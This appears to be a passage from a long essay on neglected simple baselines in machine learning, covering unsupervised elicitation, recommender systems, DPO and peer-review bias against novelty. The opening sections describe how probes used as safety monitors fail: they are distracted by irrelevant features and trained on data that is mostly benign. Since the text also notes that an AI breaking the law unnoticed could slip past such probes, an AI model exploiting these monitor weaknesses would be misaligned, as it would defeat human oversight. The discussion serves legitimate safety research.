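ICM is more complicated than CCS, and *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested which of its parts are necessary. In a simplified version, the group, which again included Roger, asked the model for answers, put those answers into the prompt as examples, asked again, and repeated this once more. On several of the same datasets, this performed nearly as well as training on correct labels. On the task of choosing the better reply, a single example with a random label came within one percentage point of using many correct ones, because the examples helped mostly by showing the model the format of the task.

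They also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the original code and settings, the accuracy of its labels for the reply task rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Someone without correct labels would not have known when to stop. Labelling 256 examples took hours on four high-end processors, whereas the simple method labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. Part of the high score on misconceptions may have come from a leak, because the consistency check used there revealed which answers to a question were equally true. CCS often came close to a probe trained with labels on easy datasets, so much of the success of all these methods may be due to easy tests.

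A month later, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) reported harder tests of CCS, principal component analysis, the repeated-prompting method and several others. The tests left out ICM, but repeated prompting gives labels of similar accuracy with much less compute. The first test repeated the Alice experiment with maths problems. A character's agreement with one of two solutions cut the accuracy of most methods by more than ten points, while extra punctuation cut it by less than five and a change of tense by less than two. Distractions that were more noticeable to the model reduced accuracy more.

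In the next test, the researchers took statements by politicians and asked whether they were factually correct. Nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead, even though the researchers had not inserted anything.

Canavan and colleagues then trained the methods on data in which one answer is much more common, as it would be for a monitor that sees mostly harmless behaviour. The task was to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones, and at least 99% of the training data was safe. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, none of the methods trained on this data scored above 0.75. A probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers, such as whether one is larger than another, scored 0.87 with a large model but 0.67 with a small one. The methods were also about as confident on political opinions, which have no correct answer, as on arithmetic. Combining several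 probes, or adding a few easy labelled questions to the training data, helped inconsistently.

The researchers could measure these failures only because they had the right answers. Someone using such a method to catch an AI breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice would have no answers to check against, and might not find out that the probe was tracking something else until after the harm had occurred.

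## Plain baselines and rejected papers elsewhere in machine learning

Burns and colleagues at least published the score of the plain method that nearly matched CCS. Researchers elsewhere in machine learning have often left the plain method out or set it up poorly. Results have been checked especially thoroughly in two fields, image recognition under unfamiliar conditions and recommender systems. In both, researchers had reported steady gains for years, but most of those gains disappeared when the older methods were set up with equal care.

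### Ordinary training and its specialised rivals

A network trained on scans from one hospital often does worse on scans from another. Researchers in domain generalization try to prevent this by training on data from several sources, called domains, and using the differences between them. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), for example, looks for features that the same final classifier can use equally well in every training domain, in the hope that they will also work in a new one. The plain alternative is ordinary training, known in the literature as empirical risk minimization, which pools all the examples and minimises the average error.

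Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods on seven collections of images. They held back one domain at a time, trained on the others and tested on the one held back. For each method, they drew 20 random sets of hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training, such as how fast the network learns. They repeated the entire study twice with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

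Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, and the specialised methods ranged from 65.5% to 67.2%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three ways of choosing the hyperparameters, and no specialised method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of them. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four standard datasets, but that comparison was less fair because they used a larger network than most earlier papers and more random cropping and recolouring of the training images. They acknowledge that the specialised methods might benefit from the same changes.

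One of the three ways of choosing hyperparameters allowed the researchers to look at results from the test domain. On a set of coloured digits, in which colour is a misleading clue to the label, IRM then scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. When the researchers chose the settings without looking at those results, the scores were 51.8% and 52.0%. IRM therefore worked as designed on these digits only when the researchers used test results to choose its settings. A paper that doesn't explain how it chose its settings could report scores like the first pair. For this reason, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard a method as incomplete until it includes a way to choose its settings.

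The result has held up fairly well. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) notes that other teams found the same pattern on WILDS, a later benchmark, and in federated learning, where the data stay on many separate devices. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) tested methods for identifying what a phone's owner is doing from its sensors. None of the alternatives was significantly better than ordinary training, and in one of the two test settings several were significantly worse. The strongest alternative, ERM++, is an improved version of ordinary training.

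Methods that combine several models, such as SWAD, are an exception. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) reports that they beat ordinary training by a large margin. But SWAD's success is weak evidence for complex methods, because SWAD averages the network's weights from many points in a single training run and doesn't use the differences between domains.

### Recommending what similar people liked

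A recommender system predicts which films, songs or products a person will want. One of the oldest methods recommends items similar to those the person already likes, and counts two items as similar if the same people chose both. If each item i has a list rᵢ with a 1 for every user who chose it and a 0 for everyone else, the similarity of items i and j is

sᵢⱼ = (rᵢ · rⱼ) / (‖rᵢ‖ ‖rⱼ‖ + h).

The numerator counts the users that the two items share, and the denominator corrects for popularity. The setting h reduces the similarity of items that few people have chosen, and anyone who leaves it at zero is testing a noticeably worse method. Suppose three people watched film A, three watched film B, and two people watched both. With h = 0, their similarity is 2/3, while two obscure films with the same single viewer get a similarity of 1, even though there is less evidence that they are similar.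 With h = 3, the popular pair scores 1/3 and the obscure pair 1/4.

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, collected 18 papers from leading conferences between 2015 and 2018 that proposed neural networks for recommendation. They could reproduce the results of only seven, even after asking the original researchers for missing code and data. For those seven, they kept the original datasets and the settings each paper reported as best, then added simple methods like the one above and tried 35 combinations of settings for each simple method. Six of the seven networks often lost to a simple method.

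Collaborative Memory Networks, one of the six, originally reported beating item similarity, but it ran that baseline without h. With tuning, item similarity placed the right item in its top five for 81.2% of users on one dataset, compared with 80.7% for the network. On another dataset, showing everybody the same list of the most popular items scored 54%, compared with 42% for the network.

Another network, SpectralCF, beat every simple method by a wide margin on the film data its authors had shared. Item popularity in their test set looked very different from what a random split would produce. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues split the data at random, as the paper had described, SpectralCF found 18.4% of the relevant films in its top 20. The list of popular films included 18.5%, and a method based on similar users found 28.8%.

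The seventh network, Mult-VAE, was 10% to 20% more accurate than the best simple method. Its advantage over SLIM, a linear model from 2011, was much smaller and depended on the measure. On the Netflix data, Mult-VAE scored 0.3756 and SLIM scored 0.3745 on the measure for which the researchers had tuned both.

The design slightly favours the simple methods, because it counts a network as beaten if any of several baselines does better. A network could easily lose by half a percentage point through bad luck, but not by 12 points to a list of bestsellers. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible networks.

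### How to beat everybody

All of this can happen without dishonesty, because researchers spend weeks tuning their own method, which they want to work, and then run the older ones with whatever settings came with the code. Shehzad and Jannach (2023), in *Everyone's a Winner! On Hyperparameter Tuning of Recommendation Models*, measured how much difference this can make. They ran seven neural recommenders with arbitrary settings, then again after tuning them. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a system puts the right items nearer the top of its list.

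| Method | Film ratings | Music ratings | Trust between users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best neural model, tuned | 0.300 | 0.056 | 0.149 |
| Worst neural model, tuned | 0.100 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Best neural model, untuned | 0.071 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| EASE, a linear model, tuned | 0.343 | 0.086 | 0.164 |

On all three datasets, the worst tuned model beat the best untuned one. The worst tuned model was always the same network, NGCF, which also lost to a list of popular items. Its inventors could still have reported a large improvement over six recent rivals by tuning only their own model. Shehzad and Jannach picked the untuned settings by hand from plausible ranges, so real default settings might do better. But they also read 21 papers from 2022 and found that only two fully documented the tuning. Six did not describe how the baselines were set up. Shehzad and Jannach admit that some of their own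 earlier papers had similar gaps.

EASE, which has a single setting to tune, beat all seven networks on all three datasets. A researcher who compared only neural models would not have noticed. Such comparisons let a weak baseline spread from paper to paper, because each new paper could truthfully report progress over the last. By 2019 several papers were using the neural collaborative filtering network as the standard to beat, although simple methods beat it on one dataset and SLIM beat it on the other.

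Researchers sometimes make a comparison unfair while trying to make it fair. Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, describe a paper that gave every model 64 numbers to represent each user and item "for a fair comparison". But how many numbers to use is one of the settings that most needs tuning, and different models need different values. Even good intentions and plenty of computing time may not be enough to make a comparison fair. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019) points out that people experienced with a method know to shuffle the data or stop training early. They may find such steps too obvious to write down, and an automatic search over settings won't discover a step that nobody included in it.

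### Six years of warnings

In 2009 Armstrong and others showed that a decade of reported improvements in text search had not accumulated, largely because the baselines were weak. By 2013 researchers were complaining about "straw man" baselines in recommender systems too. The RecSys conference started a track for reproducibility papers in 2020. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (Said, 2026) finds that this work has improved documentation but has done little to broaden the limited set of datasets, algorithms and tests that researchers use.

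The newer networks haven't done much better. Shehzad and colleagues looked at 13 recent papers on recommenders that try to infer what a user wants, such as a gift or background music. They could run the code for five, or 38%, almost the same share as in 2019. Each of the five models performed worse than at least one traditional method. In one paper's music data, the training and test sets overlapped for 17,290 of 23,566 users, so a model could score well by memorizing the training data.

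In *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress*, Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) tested four recommenders based on diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. For each one, some older method did at least as well. The accuracy of some of the diffusion models also varied by as much as 18% between runs of the same code. In an updated version of the study, Benigni and Ferrari Dacrema (2026) report that well-tuned simple methods beat even the scores in the original papers, so faulty reproduction can't explain the result.

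The same few people ran many of these studies, and they set out to find problems. But Benigni and colleagues also cite other teams who found that two methods, from 2008 and 2009, still compete with recent models when properly tuned. They also report that some graph-based networks beat traditional methods on some datasets, and that the best of these networks is often one of the simplest.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its main work on sparse autoencoders within weeks of seeing linear probes outperform them, while recommender researchers kept publishing elaborate networks for six years after a similar result. The difference probably comes from what each group needed. A team that wants to detect harmful requests needs the better tool, but someone who wants to publish a new recommender weakens their own case by tuning the old one, just as a benchmark researcher may by printing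 an error bar. Lack of computing power is a poor excuse for neglecting the older methods, since they are mostly quicker to run than the networks that replaced them.

### A few dozen labels

Researchers have recently made similar arguments in software engineering. Ganguly and Menzies (2025), in *How Low Can You Go?*, studied problems such as configuring a database to run fast. An engineer can list thousands of configurations in seconds, but has to build and test the system to find out how well each one performs. Each test provides one label. Specialised optimisers try to choose the tests cleverly. The simple alternatives include testing configurations at random, and a short program called LITE that sorts the results so far into good and bad, then tests whichever configuration looks most like the good ones.

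They ran these methods on 127 tasks, mostly from recent papers. A score of 0 means the result was no better than the average row of the table, and 100 means the method found the best row.

| Method | After 6 labels | After 24 | After 100 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 54 | 73 | 83 | 87 |
| LITE | 53 | 77 | 87 | 90 |
| SMAC, a specialised optimiser | 50 | 70 | 85 | 86 |
| TPE, a specialised optimiser | 46 | 67 | 81 | 82 |
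| DEHB, a specialised optimiser | 42 | 53 | 60 | 68 |

Ganguly and Menzies say in their summary that simple methods reach over 90% of the best result with a few dozen labels. The averages they report are lower, at 73 to 77 after 24 labels and 83 to 88 after 100. But random choice did about as well as the specialised optimiser SMAC and ran more than 10,000 times faster. The test may favour simple methods somewhat, because they pick from the rows of an existing table, while the specialised optimisers propose new combinations.

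They also give a mathematical reason to expect random choice to do well. If the best 5% of configurations count as good enough, the chance that n random picks include at least one of them is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which reaches 95% at n = 59, whatever the size of the table. But a configuration in the best 5% can still perform much worse than the very best one. If a single configuration is far better than all the others, 59 random picks will probably miss it.

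The paper includes a test for when to distrust simple methods. It divides the data into boxes of similar rows and counts how many boxes are occupied. If there are fewer than 5 per 100 rows, most rows are near-copies of one another, and 50 labels should be enough. If there are 20 or more, Ganguly and Menzies recommend a more sophisticated optimiser or a larger budget. They also advise against their simple methods in safety-critical work, where 90% of the best may not be good enough. They suspect that researchers missed these methods because people tend to improve things by adding parts and seldom think to remove any. They cite a survey of 229 software engineering papers on language models, of which only 5% included a comparison with a simpler approach.

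*Can AI be Easy?* (Menzies, Srinivasan and Ganguly, June 2026) continued the argument with a toolkit of under 1,000 lines of code. One experiment compared the original 1983 version of simulated annealing with local search, which people in the 1990s promoted as an improvement. Local search makes small changes and keeps only those that help, so it can get stuck. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a change for the worse, especially early on. On 20 tasks, annealing averaged 98 out of 100 and local search 81. But local search rose to 97 when the program restarted it after every 100 attempts without progress, a fix the older method mostly didn't need.

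In another experiment, a 30-line text filter found as many relevant research papers as an established tool on three of four collections, using about a third of the labels, and found fewer on the fourth. This study and the earlier one are not independent evidence, because they share two authors and drew on the same collection of tasks. Menzies and colleagues limit their conclusions to tables of this kind and don't expect them to apply to writing text or recognising images.

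### Where the complicated method won

The case for plain methods has weakened even for tables. Ganguly and Menzies cite research showing that methods based on decision trees beat neural networks on many tables, which was the standard view for years. In January 2025, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues published a version of TabPFN in *Nature* that overturned this view for tables of up to 10,000 rows. TabPFN is a transformer trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. It reads a new table, including the rows with known answers, and predicts the missing answers in one pass without further training. In under three seconds, it beat a combination of the strongest older classifiers that had been tuned for four hours, so a neglected baseline doesn't explain the result.

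TabPFN is complicated and expensive to build but very easy to use, because it needs almost no tuning. A method's inventors and its users may therefore disagree about whether it is simple.

Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, work out one case in which the plainer model should win. Suppose a relationship has a straight-line part that is the same everywhere and a curved part that varies from place to place. Call the curved part g where we train the model and g′ where we use it. An ideal flexible model learns both parts, while an ideal linear model learns only the straight one. In the new place, the flexible model's average squared error minus the linear model's is

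‖g‖² − 2⟨g, g′⟩,

where ‖g‖² is the average square of the curved part and ⟨g, g′⟩ is the average product of the two curved parts. If the curve keeps its shape but shrinks to a fraction k of its old size, this equals ‖g‖²(1 − 2k). With k = 0.4 the difference is 0.2‖g‖², so the linear model is better. With k = 0.6 it is −0.2‖g‖² and the flexible model is better. The linear model wins whenever less than half of the curve carries over. It has no such advantage if the straight-line part is what changes.

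### A rejection and a simplification that sold itself

Published comparisons can't show what happens to simple ideas that reviewers reject. The best-known example is probably word2vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers by training a very shallow network to predict words from their neighbours. Tomas Mikolov and his colleagues at Google removed a layer that had taken up much of the computing time in earlier networks. Mikolov recalled in 2023 that ICLR had rejected the first word2vec paper in 2013, although it accepted around 70% of submissions that year. NeurIPS accepted a second paper on the method later in 2013 and gave it an award for lasting influence in 2023.

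The rejection therefore delayed recognition by months at most, and the method spread anyway because the first paper was already public on arXiv and Google released the code. Researchers tell similar stories about dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, and knowledge distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. But we can't tell from a rejection alone whether the reviewers disliked the simplicity, the experiments or the writing.

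Direct preference optimization (DPO) had no such trouble. Developers commonly train language models on pairs of answers in which a person has marked one as better. In early 2023, they usually did this in two stages. They first trained a separate reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. They then trained the language model with reinforcement learning, using the reward model to score its answers. This second stage typically required keeping four large networks in memory, generating text throughout training, and adjusting many sensitive settings.

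In May 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford showed that a single formula could replace both stages. For a prompt x with a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, DPO minimises

−log σ( β [ log(π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)) − log(π(b|x) / π₀(b|x)) ] ).

π is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model, and σ is the logistic function that linear probes also use. β controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. The method is ordinary classification, with each pair of preferred and rejected answers as one example. At the start the two models are identical, so the expression in square brackets is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer e² (about 7) times as likely as before and the rejected one e³ (about 20) times less likely, then with β = 0.1 the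 argument of σ is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.47.

The formula follows from the older method. If we want the highest reward r with a penalty for departing from the original model, the best possible model satisfies

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z in practice, because that would mean adding up every possible answer. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π/π₀) + β log Z(x). A comparison between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards, and Z is the same for both, so it cancels. The language model's own probabilities can therefore do the job of the reward model.

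Engineers who switched to DPO needed two networks instead of four and could train on a fixed file of answers. Hugging Face used it for its Zephyr model in October 2023, and Meta used it for Llama 3 in April 2024. Meta later said that, for its large models, DPO had needed less computing than reinforcement learning and had given better results, especially at following instructions. Reviewers didn't hold the simplicity against the paper either, and NeurIPS named it a runner-up for its outstanding paper award in 2023. The derivation must have helped, since it gave the paper a surprising theoretical result as well as a simpler method.

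DPO's early success also shows that an unfair comparison can favour the simple method. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked whether people had been setting up the older method, reinforcement learning, badly. With careful tuning, it beat DPO on every task they tried, including difficult programming problems. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, whereas reinforcement learning lets a model try new ones and find out which work. Developers needed this kind of trial and error for the reasoning models that followed o1, so they went back to reinforcement learning for that part of training, even though it is more laborious.

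## What has been measured about novelty and complexity in research

ICLR rejected word2vec and NeurIPS honoured DPO, and people remember both decisions because the methods succeeded. Researchers have also measured how reviewers treat new work across many thousands of papers, most of them forgotten. Complaints about neglected simple methods tend to merge the claim that reviewers demand novelty and reject methods that look too familiar with the claim that they punish novelty and reject methods that look too strange. These measurements can separate the two. A researcher with a simple idea should stress what is new about it if reviewers demand novelty, and play that down if they punish it.

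### What journals do with unusual papers

Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, studied 27,323 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. They measured novelty from the journals in each manuscript's reference list. A pair of journals counts as atypical if few earlier papers cited both, as would be the case for a journal of insect biology and a journal of finance. They ranked every pair in a manuscript from most to least unusual, then took its novelty score from the pair a tenth of the way down and its conventionality score from the pair in the middle. A manuscript can therefore score high on both by adding a few unusual sources to a mostly conventional reference list.

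The journals accepted 32% of manuscripts on average. They accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, and the most conventional fifth 19.9 points more often than the least conventional. The preference for novelty came mainly from editors. Reviewers' recommendations hardly varied with novelty overall, but among manuscripts that reviewers liked equally well, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7 points more often than the least novel. At *Cell*, a leading biology journal, the difference was 18 points.

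The sample leaves out many rejected manuscripts, however. The researchers took the reference lists from published versions, so they could score a rejected manuscript only if it later appeared elsewhere. They could not find a published version for 46% of the manuscripts *Cell* rejected, compared with 5% of those it accepted. If the most novel rejected manuscripts were also the least likely to find another journal, the sample would make novelty look less risky than it was. Novelty still predicted acceptance in a smaller set of *Cell* submissions for which Teplitskiy and colleagues had the original files, which somewhat eases this concern.

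Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, used a stricter definition and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They examined 661,643 papers from 2001 and counted only pairs of journals that no paper since 1980 had cited together. By this definition, 89% of the papers contained nothing novel. Each new pair adds 1 − s to a paper's novelty score, where s is close to 1 if other papers tend to cite the two journals alongside the same third journals. A paper with two new pairs, whose values of s are 0.2 and 0.7, scores 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. One paper, which showed how the epilepsy and bipolar disorder drug valproic acid acts on cells, cited 42 journals, which make 861 pairs. Nine of these were new, including pairs that joined a journal on gene expression with journals on psychiatry, which put the paper in the top 1% of its field.

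Papers in the top 1% for novelty appeared in journals whose impact factors, a measure of how often a journal's recent articles are cited, were about 17% lower than for comparable papers with no new pairs. For moderately novel papers, they were about 10% lower. Both figures are adjusted for field, number of authors and number of references. Without these adjustments, novel papers appeared in journals with higher impact factors, probably because novel papers are common in the life sciences, where citation rates are high. The adjustments are reasonable, but Wang and colleagues knew only where papers were published, so they couldn't tell whether leading journals had rejected the novel ones or never received them.

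Liang, Mao and Li (2022), in *Higher Novelty, Longer Handling Process?*, looked at how long journals took to accept more than 700,000 biomedical papers published from 2001 to 2014. They defined novelty as disruption of existing knowledge. Disruption scores are usually high when later papers cite a work without also citing what it built on. As the score rose from −0.1 to 0.1, the predicted time from submission to acceptance rose from 100 to 137 days. The delay may mean that reviewers resisted the more disruptive papers, or that they checked them more carefully. Liang and colleagues had no data on rejected papers, and they note that top journals may reject papers quickly.

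Teplitskiy and colleagues provide the best evidence about decisions because only they could compare accepted papers with rejected ones. Their results also fit the other two studies better than the titles suggest. An author who combines psychiatry with gene expression may expect trouble at a leading journal in either field and submit to a smaller one. Editors may spend longer on an unusual paper but still be glad to publish it.

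The evidence that evaluators punish novelty is stronger for grants than for papers. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment at an American medical school in which evaluators systematically gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. Teplitskiy and colleagues explain the difference between grants and papers with a model by Gross and Bergstrom, in which an idea is surprising if evaluators start out doubting it. A grant applicant can only argue for such an idea, while a finished paper has results that may change evaluators' minds. Even unbiased evaluators could therefore reject surprising proposals and favour surprising papers.

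This would explain part of the difference in how chain-of-thought monitoring and inoculation prompting were received. Lanham had no results yet when she proposed reading a model's reasoning, and her readers expressed doubts. Tan's and Wichers's groups suggested something stranger but published it with experiments.

### None of these scores measures simplicity

Novelty scores based on references measure how far apart a paper's sources are, not how many parts its method has. Miller's paper on error bars applied a formula for clustered data from the social sciences to language model tests. A paper like that cites journals that rarely appear together, so it would probably count as novel, even though Miller presented his methods as borrowed. A paper on a sparse autoencoder with parts that nobody had combined before would cite much the same conference papers as the last sparse autoencoder paper,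 so it would count as conventional. A disruption score is even less informative about the method, because it depends on what other people cite later.

Researchers also disagree about how well the scores measure novelty. *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (2019) tested them against data from F1000Prime, a service where experts recommend papers. The results supported the score based on atypical pairs, which Teplitskiy and colleagues used, but cast doubt on the one based on pairs that had never occurred before.

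*Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026) is more useful here because it separates new methods from new results. It used a language model to classify 15,322 *Nature Communications* articles by whether their theory, method or results were new. The model put 98% of them in just two of seven possible categories, either new in results only or new in all three. Articles with only new results received more citations, which suggests that readers don't insist on a new method when the finding is new. But with so few articles in the other five categories, the model may have missed many cases in between. All the articles had also passed review, so their citations can't show what reviewers reject.

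### What reviewers reward in machine learning

ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of many rejected papers, so researchers can study its decisions much more directly. Reviewers give each paper an overall rating and separate scores for contribution, soundness and presentation. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) reports that the overall rating follows the contribution score most closely, then soundness. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) finds that presentation has about a third as much weight as contribution in the final decision. A simple method's acceptance therefore depends mainly on whether reviewers think it contributes something.

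In *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025) studied how reviewers judge novelty. They say ICLR explicitly asked reviewers to assess it in 2025. They searched that year's reviews for words such as "novel" and "incremental", took the 200 papers whose reviews used them most, and kept 182 after reading them. Because the papers were chosen this way, the sample is useful for studying how reviewers argue about novelty, but not for estimating how often novelty decides whether a paper is accepted.

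The reviewers often checked a paper's claims against earlier work and distinguished conceptual advances from better implementations. This distinction can count against simple methods. For example, a reviewer could easily call averaging a probe's scores over 16 tokens an implementation detail, although Anthropic's probe missed more harmful answers without this step.

Afzal and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to compare pairs of reviews of the same paper and found that the two reviews reached the same conclusion about novelty only 62.8% of the time. For one paper, half the reviewers looked at the method and half at the application, and the two groups reached opposite conclusions. About a fifth of the human assessments did not engage with earlier work. A reviewer who judges novelty without engaging with earlier work can reject a useful method for being familiar and also fail to notice that another paper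 has rediscovered an old idea.

Whole committees also disagree, as NeurIPS found when it gave some papers to two independent committees in 2014 and again in 2021. According to *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026), about half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. A single rejection, such as that of word2vec, is therefore weak evidence of what reviewers in general dislike. A rejection may also affect the next decision. *Experiments with the ICML 2020 peer-review process* (Stelmakh, 2020) describes a randomised experiment with 134 junior reviewers and 19 papers, in which the organisers told some reviewers that their paper was a resubmission. Those reviewers scored it almost one point lower on a ten-point scale. The interval runs from 0.24 to 1.30, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the assignment was random and the papers were the same.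 A good method that is rejected by chance may therefore be at a disadvantage when it is resubmitted, if reviewers know its history.

### Equations, length and long words

Many researchers suspect that papers that look difficult impress reviewers. In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025), Jung, Pyeon and colleagues compared ICLR scores with the number of equations, tables and figures in each paper. In 2025, papers with more equations and tables received higher scores for contribution. In 2022 and 2023, when reviewers scored technical and empirical novelty separately, papers with more tables and figures scored higher on empirical novelty but lower on technical novelty.

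The result for equations is the closest these studies come to showing that complexity is rewarded, but it is a correlation, and papers with many equations may also have better theory. With the 8,624 papers from 2025, even a correlation of about 0.02 would be statistically significant, so significance alone doesn't mean that equations matter much. A better test would be to give reviewers two versions of the same paper, one with an unnecessary derivation added.

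Konan and colleagues tested how well they could predict whether a paper was accepted from simple features such as its length and number of references. They used papers from ICLR and a larger set from arXiv, each with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. Length was the strongest predictor in both. In the ICLR set, a paper one standard deviation longer than average had about 1.6 times the odds of acceptance, other features being equal, which would raise a 50% chance to about 62%. The density of mathematical notation had a smaller effect in the arXiv set, raising a 50% chance to about 55%, and was not among the five strongest signs of acceptance at ICLR.

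These figures don't show that padding a paper helps. The ICLR versions dated from after the authors replied to reviewers, so some papers may have grown because a reviewer asked for another experiment. Length also isn't the same as complexity, since Kantamneni and colleagues needed a long paper to test plain linear probes on 113 datasets. Even with all the simple features combined, Konan and colleagues predicted only 61.1% of the ICLR decisions and 62.5% of the arXiv ones, when guessing would get 50%.

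There is better evidence about difficult wording, which reviewers seem to have stopped rewarding. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (Zheng, 2026) analysed 124,615 ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2025, and measured the share of each abstract made up of long words that weren't technical terms. In 2018, abstracts with more of these words received higher scores (coefficient +0.142), but by 2025 the coefficient was roughly zero (−0.015).

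Such a change could mean that reviewers' tastes had shifted, or only that different kinds of papers were using long words. To find out which, Zheng used 81,850 machine-written reviews of ICLR papers from the same eight years. One family of language models wrote them all within a few months in 2025, using the same prompt, so the standard could not have changed from one year's papers to the next. The coefficient in these reviews was +0.080 for 2018 papers and +0.082 for 2025 papers. Since the models scored papers with long words higher by about the same amount in both years, the human reviewers' tastes must have changed.

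Zheng thinks the reviewers may have discounted long words because language models made them easy to produce. The timing fits only partly, since the human coefficient was already as low as +0.018 in 2020 and near zero at the 2023 conference, whose papers date from before ChatGPT. The effect was never large. In 2018 to 2020, moving from a typical abstract to one at the 90th percentile for long words corresponded to an increase of 0.075 standard deviations in a reviewer's score. Jung and colleagues had reported that a somewhat difficult style became an advantage after ChatGPT, but when Zheng ran a similar analysis on abstracts, the later correlations were indistinguishable from zero.

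A reviewer who has learned to ignore words like "multifaceted" in an abstract may still be impressed by a twelve-part architecture. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) recommends that reviewers favor a paper with one simple idea that improves performance and two that failed over a paper that gets the same improvement by combining three ideas without testing them separately. The simple paper shows which idea worked, but it has to report two failures, while the complicated paper can present all three ideas as contributions.

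### People add before they remove

Reviewers can only judge the methods that researchers think of and submit. In 2021 Gabrielle Adams and others reported in *Nature* that people systematically overlook solutions that remove something. Ganguly and Menzies describe two of the tasks. One was to make a pattern of coloured tiles more symmetrical, which people could do by removing a few tiles. The other was to make a LEGO tower hold more weight, which they could do by removing a small piece that held up the top precariously. People rarely did either. They overlooked removal less when reminded that it was an option, so at least part of the problem was that they hadn't thought of it. In a replication by Fillon and others, people added something 1,155 times and removed something 297 times.

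Building with LEGO is very different from machine learning research. A researcher spends months on a method and has colleagues who can point out an unnecessary part. Unlike the people in the experiments, researchers also have a reason to add parts, since each one may count as a contribution. Still, the finding could help explain how methods become needlessly complicated. If a recommender network performs badly, its inventor is more likely to think of adding a layer than of removing one and checking whether the results get worse. Mikolov's team removed a layer, and DPO removed a whole model. Such simplifications may be valuable partly because few people look for them.

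The experiments explain less about how people treated the methods in AI safety. Filtering dangerous text out of the training data does remove something, but plenty of people had thought of it and lacked a cheap way to test it. Error bars are an addition, so a tendency to overlook removals can't explain why researchers left them out. That tendency probably matters more when someone is designing a method than when others are deciding whether to use it. A laboratory could easily remind designers to consider removals by requiring every paper to report what happens when each part of its method is taken out in turn. Many papers already do this under the name of ablation.

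### Measuring a long sleep

Citation researchers call a paper with delayed recognition a "sleeping beauty". Qing Ke and others proposed a way to measure this in 2015 that doesn't require anyone to decide how long a sleep has to be. Draw a straight line from the paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year. For each year up to the peak, take the gap between the line and the actual number of citations, and divide it by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none. The score is the sum:

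B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ),

where cₜ is the number of citations in year t and ℓₜ is the height of the line. Suppose a paper receives 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9 citations in its first five years.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Height of the line | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Gap divided by citations | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

A paper with 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9 citations scores 12. A paper with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 citations stays exactly on the line and scores 0. The division keeps popular papers from scoring high just because their numbers are bigger. With 10, 10, 10, 10 and 90 citations, the gaps and the numbers we divide them by are both ten times as large, so the score is still 12.

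Wang and colleagues measured delay differently, by checking which papers were among the 1% most cited in their field after different numbers of years. The most novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be in that group when the researchers counted citations over less than three years. From the fourth year they were more likely, and after 15 years their odds were 57% higher. They were also more likely than ordinary papers to be among the least cited 10%, so an uncited novel paper is not necessarily good work that will be recognized later.

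Highly novel papers owed much of their eventual success to other fields. They were no more likely than ordinary papers to become top-cited in their home field, but had 95% higher odds of becoming top-cited outside it. Part of the delay is therefore the time work takes to spread between disciplines. This may apply to error bars, which came to language model testing from other sciences, but hardly to chain-of-thought monitoring, which stayed within one field, among people who knew each other.

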